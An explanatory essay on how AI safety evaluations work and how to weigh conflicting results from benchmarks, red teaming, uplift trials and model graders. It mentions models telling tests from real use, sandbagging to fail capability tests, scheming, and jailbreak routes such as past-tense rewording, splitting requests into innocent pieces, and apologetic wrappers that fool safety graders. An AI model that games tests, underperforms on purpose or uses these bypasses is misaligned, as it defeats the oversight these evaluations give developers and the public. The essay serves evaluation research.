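# Using several evaluation methods to judge AI safety, and combining results that conflict

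## Kinds of AI safety evaluation and what a score can show

An AI safety evaluation gathers evidence about the harm an AI model could do or help people do. Developers run evaluations during training, before release and while people are using the model. Government institutes and independent groups also run them. Most of the models tested are general-purpose, like the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and code and can operate software with little supervision. Evaluators worry most about models helping with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and about people losing control of a system that acts on its own.

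Nobody can test for these harms directly. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that evaluators of biological risk do not carry out a biological attack. They measure something related, such as whether the model gives sound laboratory advice or whether people plan faster with its help, and then infer the risk from the results, an inference that can go wrong in many ways.

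The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists evaluation methods including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and studies with human participants. Companies that sign must choose methods that suit the model and the risk, and include some open-ended testing.

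### The main methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators put to every model in the same way. The score is usually an average, such as the percentage of correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives two examples from biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks like interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The VCT, a test of virology troubleshooting, has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists. When answers are free text, a second language model often grades them with an expert-written rubric.

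Benchmarks are quick to run. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by UK AISI (then the British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), estimates that the tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. But public questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to popular tests, according to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025). Models can also find shortcuts to the right option in multiple-choice questions, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. UK AISI advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

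In an agentic task test, evaluators give the model a job with many steps instead of a question. They use a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, prompts it again after each step and helps it recover from errors. UK AISI often uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden on a target computer, and a program can score the result. Evaluators can also give partial credit for milestones, which shows how close a model is to a level it has not reached. The environment and scaffold take effort to build, and a poor scaffold lowers a good model's score.

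In expert red teaming, specialists play the adversary. Some work through a set scenario, such as a particular crime, step by step to see where the model helps. Others start from a broad goal ("make a lot of money" is UK AISI's example) and see how far the model can take them. The exercise produces a set of transcripts, a list of attacks that worked and the specialists' opinion of how serious they are. Zhang reports that when experts tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in this way, the emerging view was that the model speeds up research but does not produce truly new ideas. Red teams can adapt to the model, which a fixed test does not allow. But red teaming takes a great deal of expert time, so it covers less ground, and UK AISI usually tests each scenario only once. Bengio and colleagues warn that a different team, other instructions, more rounds of attack or more tools can change the outcome.

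In a human uplift trial, one group has the model and another has only existing tools such as internet search. Both do the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, and the result is the difference in their performance. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and UC Berkeley in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search. Such trials come closest to measuring whether a model makes a person more dangerous, which is the question that matters for misuse. But they are slow, hard to design and impractical to run for every risk, and their participants vary. CSET cites a 2024 RAND study on planning biological attacks in which participants' expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model.

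Because the costs differ so much, UK AISI proposed testing in stages, starting with automated tests. A worrying result triggers one to two weeks of manual work with some red teaming, and a large jump in capability triggers several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift trial. The institute acknowledges that if the automated tests miss a problem, the more expensive tests would not be run.

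All of these methods look at behaviour. Researchers can also inspect a model's internals, the numbers that pass through its network while it works, and try to link patterns in them to what the model does. The result is a claim about mechanism, such as that a certain pattern of activity accompanies false answers. This work requires specialists and access that outsiders rarely have. Bengio and colleagues have reservations about current techniques because a model spreads its information over billions of parameters, the techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions, and careless use of them gives misleading results. Burden and colleagues exclude such work from their definition of evaluation.

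Monitoring gathers evidence after a model is released. Developers collect user feedback, analyse usage logs, pay outsiders who report flaws, and search public forums and known malware for traces of their model. They also write incident reports when something goes badly wrong. Under the European Commission's code, a company has two days to file a first report after learning that its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. This evidence comes from real users and real harm, but it arrives late, and the number of reports depends on who notices a harm and reports it.

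### From a score to a safety judgement

A metric is a rule that turns the results of an evaluation into a number or grade. If a model answers 161 of the 322 virology questions correctly, dividing the number of correct answers by the total gives a score of 50%. Another metric would give a different number for the same answers. Burden and colleagues distinguish averages, which benchmarks typically produce, from extremes such as the worst single response, which matter more to someone looking for danger.

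Evaluators use the 322 questions to measure the ability to help with laboratory virology. The property an evaluation is meant to measure is called the construct. A score of 50% is an observation, and it takes an argument to get from that score to a claim about the construct, such as that the model is a competent laboratory adviser.

Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one use and not for another. The 50% may be good evidence that the model knows some virology but poor evidence that a beginner could grow a virus with the model's help. The European code distinguishes internal from external validity. A result has internal validity if it is accurate within the test setting, which requires, for example, enough questions and no test answers in the training data. It has external validity if it is a fair guide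 to behaviour outside that setting. External validity is hard to achieve. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

Reliability is how consistent a result is when evaluators repeat the measurement with a fresh run, another grader or another sample of questions from the same source. The nearest term in the European code is reproducibility. A reliable score can still be invalid, as when a model consistently scores high because it can rule out the wrong options by their clumsy phrasing.

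A threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which a result triggers an action. Zhang counts twelve developers with published safety policies and describes such policies as if-then commitments, under which a company restricts access to a model or withholds its release if, for example, the model's measured ability in offensive hacking crosses the threshold. The European code also requires companies to leave a safety margin, partly in case their tests missed something.

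The safety judgement is the overall conclusion about a model's risk, used to decide whether to train, release or restrict the model. Scores are evidence for this conclusion but cannot replace it. Companies that sign the European code, for example, must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and a percentage score on a set of questions is not an estimate of either.

### Capability, propensity and the deployed system

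The same percentage can mean different things depending on which version of the model evaluators tested and what they were trying to find out.

Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort, called elicitation, to draw it out. To measure capability, evaluators need the model without its safeguards. UK AISI asks developers for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to turn off other safeguards and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on tasks the evaluator chooses.

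Propensity is what a model tends to do: whether it makes things up, deceives its users or resists correction. A model may be able to write a phishing email but never write one unasked. When testing propensity, a realistic setting matters as much as effort. Some evaluators build honeypots, situations in which the model could misbehave and seems to be unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a honeypot can expose a misaligned model but can never give robust evidence of an aligned one, since a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave well. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use.

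System-level safety evaluations test the product that people use, including its refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. Evaluators attack the whole system to see what they can extract. If the released model answers none of the virology questions, that is a good result for the system, but it doesn't show whether the model could answer them, because it may have refused questions it knew the answers to.

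For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a capability result comes close to being a safety result. Users can run the model outside the developer's servers, remove its filters and train away its refusals. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological risk, as Zhang reports.

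### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

A model can do X if at least one way of using it produces X, so one success is enough to show that it can. A failure rules out only the methods the evaluators tried. Other prompts, tools or further training might still produce X. Barnett and Thiergart describe evaluations as setting a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

CyberSecEval 2 is a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of its buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold (the software around it), and the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% in several. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the example still shows how much a score can depend on the scaffold.

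A success also needs careful interpretation. The model may have seen the answer in training. UK AISI tunes its prompts on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because using the same tasks for both can inflate the result. A success in a tidy test environment also shows only that the model has the ability there, not how much of it carries over to a messier one.

Barnett and Thiergart hold that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent, and this is clearly right for a quick test. They allow an exception in principle for misuse. If the evaluators are better at eliciting capabilities than any likely attacker, because they have a model without refusal training and can fine-tune it, their failure is a reason to expect the attacker to fail too. The European code sets a weaker standard of the same kind, requiring elicitation to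 at least match the skill of the relevant misusers. But evaluators can outdo a lone amateur much more easily than a state, and they lose their advantage if somebody steals the model's parameters. The exception also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that its testers never found.

Tests of safeguards are one-sided in the same way, because one working attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week without a successful attack does not prove that there is none. Researchers have bypassed refusal training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In February 2026 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, it could not confidently rule out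 that the model could help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction.

### One request, three results

In an invented example, a person with no laboratory training asks a model why a culture of a dangerous virus keeps dying and what to change. Three teams test the released model with its safeguards on. All the figures here are also invented.

The benchmark team writes the request in 200 wordings and counts refusals. The model refuses 196 of them, so the score is 98%. The red team, made up of two virologists, gets a full answer after four hours by breaking the request into small, innocent-looking questions, and judges the advice sound. The trial team recruits 100 beginners and sets them a harmless stand-in task. Of the 50 given the model, 11 succeed, compared with 8 of the 50 given only internet search, so the uplift is 6 percentage points.

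The teams report the share of wordings refused, a working attack and a difference between two groups of people. These results cannot be converted into one another, but they do not contradict each other. The 98% refusal rate is an average over the wordings the team wrote, and an attacker can keep trying after a refusal. If each new wording had an independent 2% chance of getting through, 35 tries would give slightly better than even odds of an answer (1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 0.51). The red team's attack shows that experts can extract the advice, but experts may need it least. The 6-point difference between the groups has a standard error of about 8 points because the groups were small, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 21.

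All three teams tested the model with its safeguards on. How much virology it knows without them is another separate quantity, and measuring it would require testing a helpful-only version on the questions.

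## Why use several methods, and why some results count for more

The three teams in the virology example reported a 98% refusal rate, a working attack and an uplift of 6 points with a wide margin of error. Someone now has to decide whether to release the model, and how much each result should count. Methodological pluralists hold that one question often needs several methods, and that each method deserves weight according to its merits for that question. They would therefore not rely only on the method they trust most, or average the three results as if they were equals.

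### Relativism, eclecticism and value pluralism

A pluralist about evaluation can believe that there is a single fact about how much the model helps beginners, and that some tests measure it badly. This differs from relativism, the view that every result is equally valid. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) similarly separates the question of what intelligence is from the question of how to test it. A researcher may believe that intelligence is one universal process and still use different tests in different domains, because nobody has a workable universal test yet.

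Eclecticism means using whatever methods are available. For example, a developer with many multiple-choice questions but no laboratory might report twenty biology benchmark scores without asking whether any of them is relevant to what a beginner could do in a laboratory. A pluralist has to justify including each method and leaving out others.

Methodological pluralism concerns how to find things out, unlike value pluralism, which concerns what people want from AI. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) traces value pluralism to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that human goods can be real and legitimate and still be incompatible. For example, a hospital may want a model that discusses lethal drug doses frankly while a school may not, and more testing won't settle that difference. But if two teams disagree about whether a beginner could grow a virus with the model's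 help, better evidence could resolve their disagreement, because both want to know the same thing.

### Testing the argument for pluralism

The case for using several methods runs like this:

1. Every method has blind spots, meaning failures that it would not reveal.
2. Different methods have different blind spots.
3. Nobody can show that one method beats all the others.
4. So a safety judgement should draw on several methods.

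Few people dispute that every method has blind spots. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) explains why Google DeepMind added studies with human participants to the benchmarks and red teaming it used on its Gemini models. Benchmarks and red teaming can show that a model gives out false information, but not whether readers will believe it. This reason still holds, although those Gemini models are long out of date.

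The claim that the methods have different blind spots is much shakier. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 safety benchmarks for agents, meaning models that act through software tools. Thirty-four put the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off imitation of a working environment, and only five use software containers or live systems. Twenty-six give the agent only a few constrained tools, so it may look safe because it couldn't do damage. None systematically measures how safety declines over a long interaction, and nobody has checked the results against records of real incidents. A developer that ran all 40 would still know very little about how its agent behaves several days into a real job.

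The same thing can happen within a single safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they conclude that the stealth tests are less independent than their number suggests. The case relies heavily on tests of behaviour, and the developer had not ruled out sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Sandbagging alone could make a model fail every one of those tests.

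Some kinds of evidence have different blind spots, but tests of the same kind often share them, so an evaluator should ask what would make two tests fail together before counting them as separate evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point to aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where product testing is never enough on its own and assessors also examine how the organisation designs and runs the product. Such evidence has its own weaknesses, since a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. However, a model cannot distort an inspection of its developer's change records by deliberately underperforming, as it might on a test.

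In the claim that no method can be shown to dominate, "dominate" means to be at least as good as another method in every respect that matters for a given question, and better in at least one. For misuse by beginners, the human uplift trial is the strongest candidate, but a trial with 50 people in each group can miss a large effect. A benchmark is less realistic but faster and more precise, so neither method dominates the other.

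It is also hard to show that one method predicts harm better than the others. Ranking methods this way would require comparing their test results with records of which models went on to cause harm, and none of the 40 agent benchmarks includes that comparison. Without it, one method might be the best for some question and nobody would know. This is a reason to use several methods for now, but it doesn't show that several will always be necessary. A single method can be enough for a narrow question. For example, a developer who wants to know whether last night's update made the model refuse fewer of the same 200 requests can send them again and count the refusals.

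Even if all of this holds, adding a method is justified only if it is worth the resources it takes and won't make the judgement worse. An evaluator who averages in a bad test may end up further from the truth than before. Using several methods therefore only works if evaluators can discard results, or at least give them less weight, and can explain why.

### Good reasons to discount a result

The easiest case is a result from a broken instrument. Evaluators should exclude it entirely, rather than give it less weight, until someone repairs the instrument and scores the answers again. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on questions from four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored responses in all. Each model answered the same questions both directly and inside each of three scaffolds. For one benchmark, a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.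 Gringras found that replacing this judge with a classifier that looks for keywords typical of refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In a related test of commercial agent software, a bug in the code for reading answers produced a false gap of 48 percentage points.

A test can also work properly but measure the wrong thing. Gringras publicly registered questions meant to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but they turned out to test knowledge of computer science. They asked models for facts about themselves, such as whether they use self-attention (a standard component of language models). The scores were worthless as evidence about sycophancy, so Gringras replaced the questions but kept the old ones as a control, because they could still show whether scaffolds interfere with plain factual recall.

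The last reason to give a result less weight is that the test left out the conditions of use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) criticises benchmarks for this when they test a model only through a programming interface, which most users never use. An organisation that relies on these benchmarks cannot know whether the product its customers use is as accurate as the tested model, or applies its safety mechanisms as consistently.

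This ground is easy to misuse because every test differs from real use in some way, so an evaluator needs a reason to think the difference matters. Gringras found that two of the three scaffolds moved the pooled safety score by less than one point, so for those, the bare model's score was a decent guide on average. The third scaffold, which splits a task into pieces and merges the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points. Its effect varied by model. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points with this scaffold and Llama 4 gained 18.8. These changes arose partly because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it divided up the question, so the model was no longer taking the same test. That is still a reason not to apply the bare model's score to a product built this way, but it does not show that the model itself had become less safe.

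Being outnumbered is not a reason to discount a result. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, criticise the habit of settling disagreements between human raters by majority vote. The vote can discard the judgments of the people who know most, for instance when a few experts on hate speech disagree with a crowd of casual raters. They argue that disagreement is informative in factual tasks as well as political or ethical ones. They also insist that only relevant disagreement counts, so dissent alone is not a reason to keep a result. In the virology example, the one successful attack still matters despite the 196 refusals.

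To test any of these reasons, evaluators can ask whether they would have accepted it if the result had come out the other way. For example, a developer that dismisses a worrying trial because it had only 100 participants should not be willing to rely on a reassuring trial of the same size.

### Fitness for purpose

How much weight a result deserves depends on what the evaluator wants to know, so pluralists can reject a single master method without treating all methods as equal. A method suits a question if its result would probably differ depending on the true answer. If the question is whether an expert attacker can get past the safeguards, the red team's attack settles it and the refusal rate adds little. If the question is whether beginners become more capable, the trial should count most, but its margin of error is too wide to give an answer yet. The benchmark is the best of the three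 for tracking small changes between versions.

The same evidence can therefore support one claim more strongly than another. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on those particular tasks. They judged that the same tests gave weak support to the claim that the model lacks such stealth in deployment.

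Weidinger and colleagues use two separate kinds of evaluation. Developers use development evaluations to check a model's progress during training, so they run them often and can see the questions. Assurance evaluations inform the decision to release, so they use prompts that the development team cannot see. A development score is a poor basis for a release decision because the team has spent months improving it.

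Judging a test by its fitness for purpose depends on somebody stating the purpose. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as a research exercise. Almost any test is fit for some purpose, so if the purpose stays vague, a developer can choose one that suits the test after the results are in.

### Keeping metrics that contradict each other

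So far the aim has been to find out one thing as well as possible. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, go further and argue that developers should keep metrics that cannot all be satisfied at once. Their main example is fairness. Suppose a filter flags accounts as malicious in two groups of users. Three reasonable demands are that a flag be equally trustworthy in both groups, that the filter miss the same share of malicious accounts in both, and that it wrongly flag the same share of innocent ones. An equation from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova ties these together:

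FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of accounts that are malicious, PPV the share of flags that are correct, FNR the share of malicious accounts the filter misses, and FPR the share of innocent accounts it flags. Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of flags are correct and the filter misses 20% of malicious accounts. If half the accounts in the first group are malicious and a fifth in the second, the filter wrongly flags 20% of innocent users in the first group and 5% in the second. Better engineering cannot remove this gap while PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups, unless the filter becomes perfect.

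Dai and Xiao give three reasons to keep conflicting metrics rather than follow the usual practice of picking one. First, each metric reflects what some group of people means by fairness, so dropping it excludes that group's view. Second, a concept like fairness has no single definition, and a full set of metrics captures more of it than any one metric does. Third, training a model on conflicting metrics together makes it harder for the model to exploit quirks in any one of them. They cite a medical-imaging study in which an added privacy constraint lowered performance by 2% on the hospital's own test data but improved it by 5% at outside hospitals.

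Dai and Xiao's argument about silenced groups is an argument for value pluralism, so it applies when people disagree about what a model ought to do, but not about what it can do. The argument from partial definitions applies better to safety, since "safe" is at least as loose a word as "fair". But Dai and Xiao want to include all possible metrics, which goes too far. A keyword classifier that misreads refusals, for example, doesn't capture a part of safety that other metrics miss. The training argument doesn't fit safety testing well, because a metric stops being an independent check once developers train on it, which is why Google DeepMind hid its assurance prompts.

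Their practical advice is still sensible. They want developers to set tolerances, so that a model passes if it comes close enough on every metric. They cite a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying fairness metrics that no model can satisfy exactly. In the invented filter example, tolerances could work if the shares of malicious accounts were closer. At 30% and 25% instead of 50% and 20%, the gap in wrongly flagged users would shrink from 15 points to about 2, which a regulator might accept. They also propose a "Metric Provenance Sheet", a document stating what each metric measures, where it falls short and whose values it reflects.

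Regulators and customers need an agreed standard to compare models, but that standard can include several tests. Dai and Xiao argue that a regulator can set an acceptable range on each of several metrics, which is as clear a rule as a single pass mark. Car buyers can compare cars because a testing body puts every car through the same set of crashes, and as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* remarks, no one would accept a car safety rating based on a single run under a single condition.

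Comparing models requires everyone to run the same tests in the same way, and AI evaluation has not reached that point. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT have standardised important parts of safety and refusal testing, but finds no protocol covering several dimensions of safety that evaluators apply consistently across the leading models. The objection is right that this is a real loss, because if every developer chooses its own mix of tests, nobody can tell whether one model is safer or merely had easier tests. Running a common core of tests on every model, with further tests chosen to suit each one, would meet most of the objection. The further tests would still be the hardest to compare, and they may matter most for the decision.

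### What simulated scientists gain from different standards

Some pluralists go further and claim that a research community does better when its members judge by different standards. Michelini and Osorio (2025) tested this with a computer simulation in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* In their basic set-up, 30 scientists look for a good approach to a problem. An approach consists of ten yes-or-no choices, and each scientist scores it by their own standards. In each round, each scientist changes one choice and keeps the change if it improves their score. They then look at their contacts' approaches and copy one if they score it higher than their own.

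When all the scientists shared one standard, they quickly settled on the same approach, often a mediocre one. They did better in the long run if each talked to only two neighbours, because bad ideas spread more slowly. Communities whose scientists had different standards explored more. With a moderate amount of disagreement, they eventually beat the uniform communities, but only if everyone talked to everyone and shared the approaches they had rejected, because an approach one scientist rejects may be useful to another. They trailed for the first 30 to 40 of the 150 rounds.

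The result depends heavily on what counts as success. Michelini and Osorio measured how satisfied the scientists were by their own standards. When they instead scored everyone by one scientist's standard, treated as the correct one, the diverse communities never did better, and did worse the more they disagreed. They also assumed that all the standards were legitimate, leaving aside ones shaped by financial interests, which is a big assumption to carry over to companies testing their own products.

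How much a model helps someone grow a virus has a right answer, so the simulation gives no reason to let each company judge that question by its own standard of proof. This is compatible with methodological pluralism, since people can use many methods to meet a shared standard. Even when there was one correct standard, the diverse communities in the simulation benefited from sharing all their results, including the rejected ones. In practice, as Michelini and Osorio point out, scientists often don't publish failed work because doing so takes effort and brings little reward. A company has a stronger motive to withhold an embarrassing safety result.

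### Picking the flattering result

The most serious objection to using several methods is that a developer can publish whichever result looks best. Suppose a model is dangerous and a developer runs five independent tests, each with a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the developer can choose to publish only one result, it has a 67% chance of finding a reassuring one (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67), compared with 20% if it had run a single test. If it must publish all five, the chance that all of them are reassuring is about 0.03% (0.2^5).

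Researchers have as much room to pick a favourable result when choosing how to analyse the data as when choosing which tests to run. Gringras listed 29 choices in the analysis, including the scoring method and which models to include. One scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer. In the main analysis, it lowered measured safety slightly, by 0.8 points, but 74% of 384 other ways of analysing the data showed that it significantly improved safety. Someone who wanted to sell this scaffold could have reported one of those analyses without making up any data.

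The little direct evidence on how often this happens in AI safety comes from research papers, not companies' release reports. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reviewed ten alignment papers and found that only one met the study's criterion for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim (95% interval: 0 to 28%). The sample is very small and only one person read the papers, but the result is enough to suggest that independent checks are not routine. A larger study with a second reader is under way.

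The standard remedy in other sciences is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Gringras calls it virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. For a safety judgement, evaluators would state in the plan which question each method is meant to answer, which results take priority if they conflict, and what would justify discarding a result. In the virology example, a developer could have written down beforehand that any complete answer extracted by the red team counts as a failure of the safeguards. It could not then present the 98% refusal rate as the main finding and leave the attack to an appendix.

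Plans go wrong, as the sycophancy questions show. If Gringras had stuck to the plan, the published study of sycophancy would not have measured it. Gringras also added a sixth AI model after registering and replaced the planned statistical model. Because the plan was registered, readers can see the changes and judge the reasons for them.

Open-ended red teaming is harder to plan, because nobody can list the attacks in advance. A plan can still specify who does the testing, how long they have and what access they get, and require them to report everything they find. A dangerous capability has to count even if no one planned to test for it, but a reassuring result from a test added at the last minute deserves suspicion.

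A developer that commits to its tests in advance can still choose weak ones. A company could register a trial with 50 people in each group, run it as promised and truthfully report no significant uplift, even though a trial of that size would probably miss an uplift of 10 points. To prevent this, someone outside the company can write the plan, or at least approve it before testing starts.

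## Accuracy, robustness and coverage as standards for an evaluation

Writing a test plan in advance helps only if its author can tell a good evaluation from a weak one. Thomas Kuhn (1977) considered a similar question about scientific theories in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, which lists five characteristics of a good theory. Such a theory agrees with observations (accuracy), contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories (consistency), explains more than it was designed to explain (scope), brings order to facts that would otherwise look unrelated (simplicity) and leads to new discoveries (fruitfulness).

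Kuhn pointed out that each of these standards is imprecise and that they often conflict. Even accuracy may not be enough to choose between two theories. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weight changes observed in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had hardly addressed. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which facts mattered more, and they could reasonably disagree.

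McMullin (1983), in *Values in Science*, called such characteristics epistemic values, features that we have reason to believe will help us reach the truth about the world. His examples include accuracy in a measurement and reproducibility in an experiment, so the idea extends beyond theories. He also distinguished judging how far something has a feature from judging how much the feature matters. Two evaluators may agree that a test covers only a few risks and still disagree about how serious that limitation is.

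In course notes from the University of Pittsburgh (2011), the philosopher John Norton objects that Kuhn never explains why his values lead to the truth. A cult can also have a stable set of values and argue about them at length. McMullin answers that scientists learned from centuries of experience which values go with successful prediction, and that philosophers can explain why. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, count a feature as an epistemic value if it works like evidence, raising or lowering the probability that a hypothesis is true. Low cost does not qualify, because it gives no reason to believe a test's result, though it may be a good reason to run the test.

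Accuracy, robustness and coverage are the epistemic values that matter most for an AI safety evaluation. Accuracy is how close the evaluation's result is to the true value of what it is meant to measure. Robustness is how little the result varies when something that should not affect it changes, such as the choice of grader. Coverage is the share of relevant risks, users and conditions that the evaluation examines.

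These words also describe models, which causes confusion. A model that answers half of a set of virology questions correctly has an accuracy of 50%, but the evaluation is accurate only if 50% is the right figure. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting evaluations, lists robustness twice, once as a property of the model and once as a property of the evaluation. A robust model might refuse a dangerous request however the user words it, but the evaluation is not robust if its grader scores the same refusals differently from day to day.

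A model sometimes refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another. Its score will then depend on the wording, and a good test should show this. To find out whether the test is at fault, evaluators can keep the model's answers fixed and change only how they grade them.

### Accuracy: what grader error does to a rate

Paying people to grade thousands of free-text answers is expensive, so evaluators often have a second language model grade them instead. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge".

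Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. A grader catches 90% of the harmful answers, or 180, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 harmless ones, or 490. It therefore reports 670 harmful answers, a rate of 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Almost three-quarters of the flagged answers are harmless, because the model gives far more harmless answers than harmful ones.

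In general, if h is the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers the grader catches and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the reported rate r is on average

r = s × h + f × (1 − h)

An evaluator who knows s and f can solve this for the true rate:

h = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives the correct 2%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for a model's failure rate.

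*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates above, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when a third of the answers are harmful. Most released models should be well below that on ordinary requests, so this grader would make them look worse than they are. It would also make improvements look smaller. If the developer halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to about 5.9%.

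Evaluators estimate s and f by having people label a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. This calibration sample has to be large when harm is rare. If people label 200 harmless answers to estimate the 5% false-alarm rate, the uncertainty in that rate alone gives the corrected 2% a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 2,400 labels. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty, which here would be the harmless answers.

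Correction works badly if the grader is weak. As s gets closer to f, the formula divides by a smaller number, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable. If s and f are equal, the grader is as likely to flag a harmless answer as a harmful one, and no formula can recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines graders of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. The grader caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect, and in one case flagged nothing. A rate near zero from a grader like this is very weak evidence of the true rate. Even without false alarms, a grader that caught a fifth of harmful answers would report 10% when the true rate was 50%.

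Evaluators often measure a grader's errors on one model and then use the grader on another. The formula still works if the new model gives more or fewer harmful answers, but it fails if s or f has changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated safety graders with human labels on answers that four open-weight models gave under attack. The graders became less accurate when the tested model, the attack or the topic changed. The sample was harder to grade than usual because people labelled only answers that another automated grader had flagged as harmful. The result is still a good reason to recalibrate the grader for each new model, especially if the evaluation includes attacks.

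### Robustness: graders that reward an apology

Evaluators can test robustness by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the result changes. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models used as safety graders this way. The data came from 576 prompts on misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse material. For each pair of answers to a prompt, three trained people had judged which answer was safer.

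They tried five changes: adding an apology at the start, adding a fake authoritative source, adding a friendly offer of further help at the end, rewriting the answer to make it longer, and swapping the order in which the grader saw the two answers. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered answer apologises and says that the chatbot cannot respond, then supplies the same tweets.

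In the first test, the grader compared an answer with a copy that had one of these changes. The two were equally safe, so the correct verdict was a tie. Apologetic wording alone shifted preferences by up to 98%, measured as the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the share it lost. GPT-4 Turbo was the most affected grader and almost always rated the apologetic copy as safer. But Command R Plus was close to neutral, and the smaller Command R tended to rate the apologetic copy as less safe.

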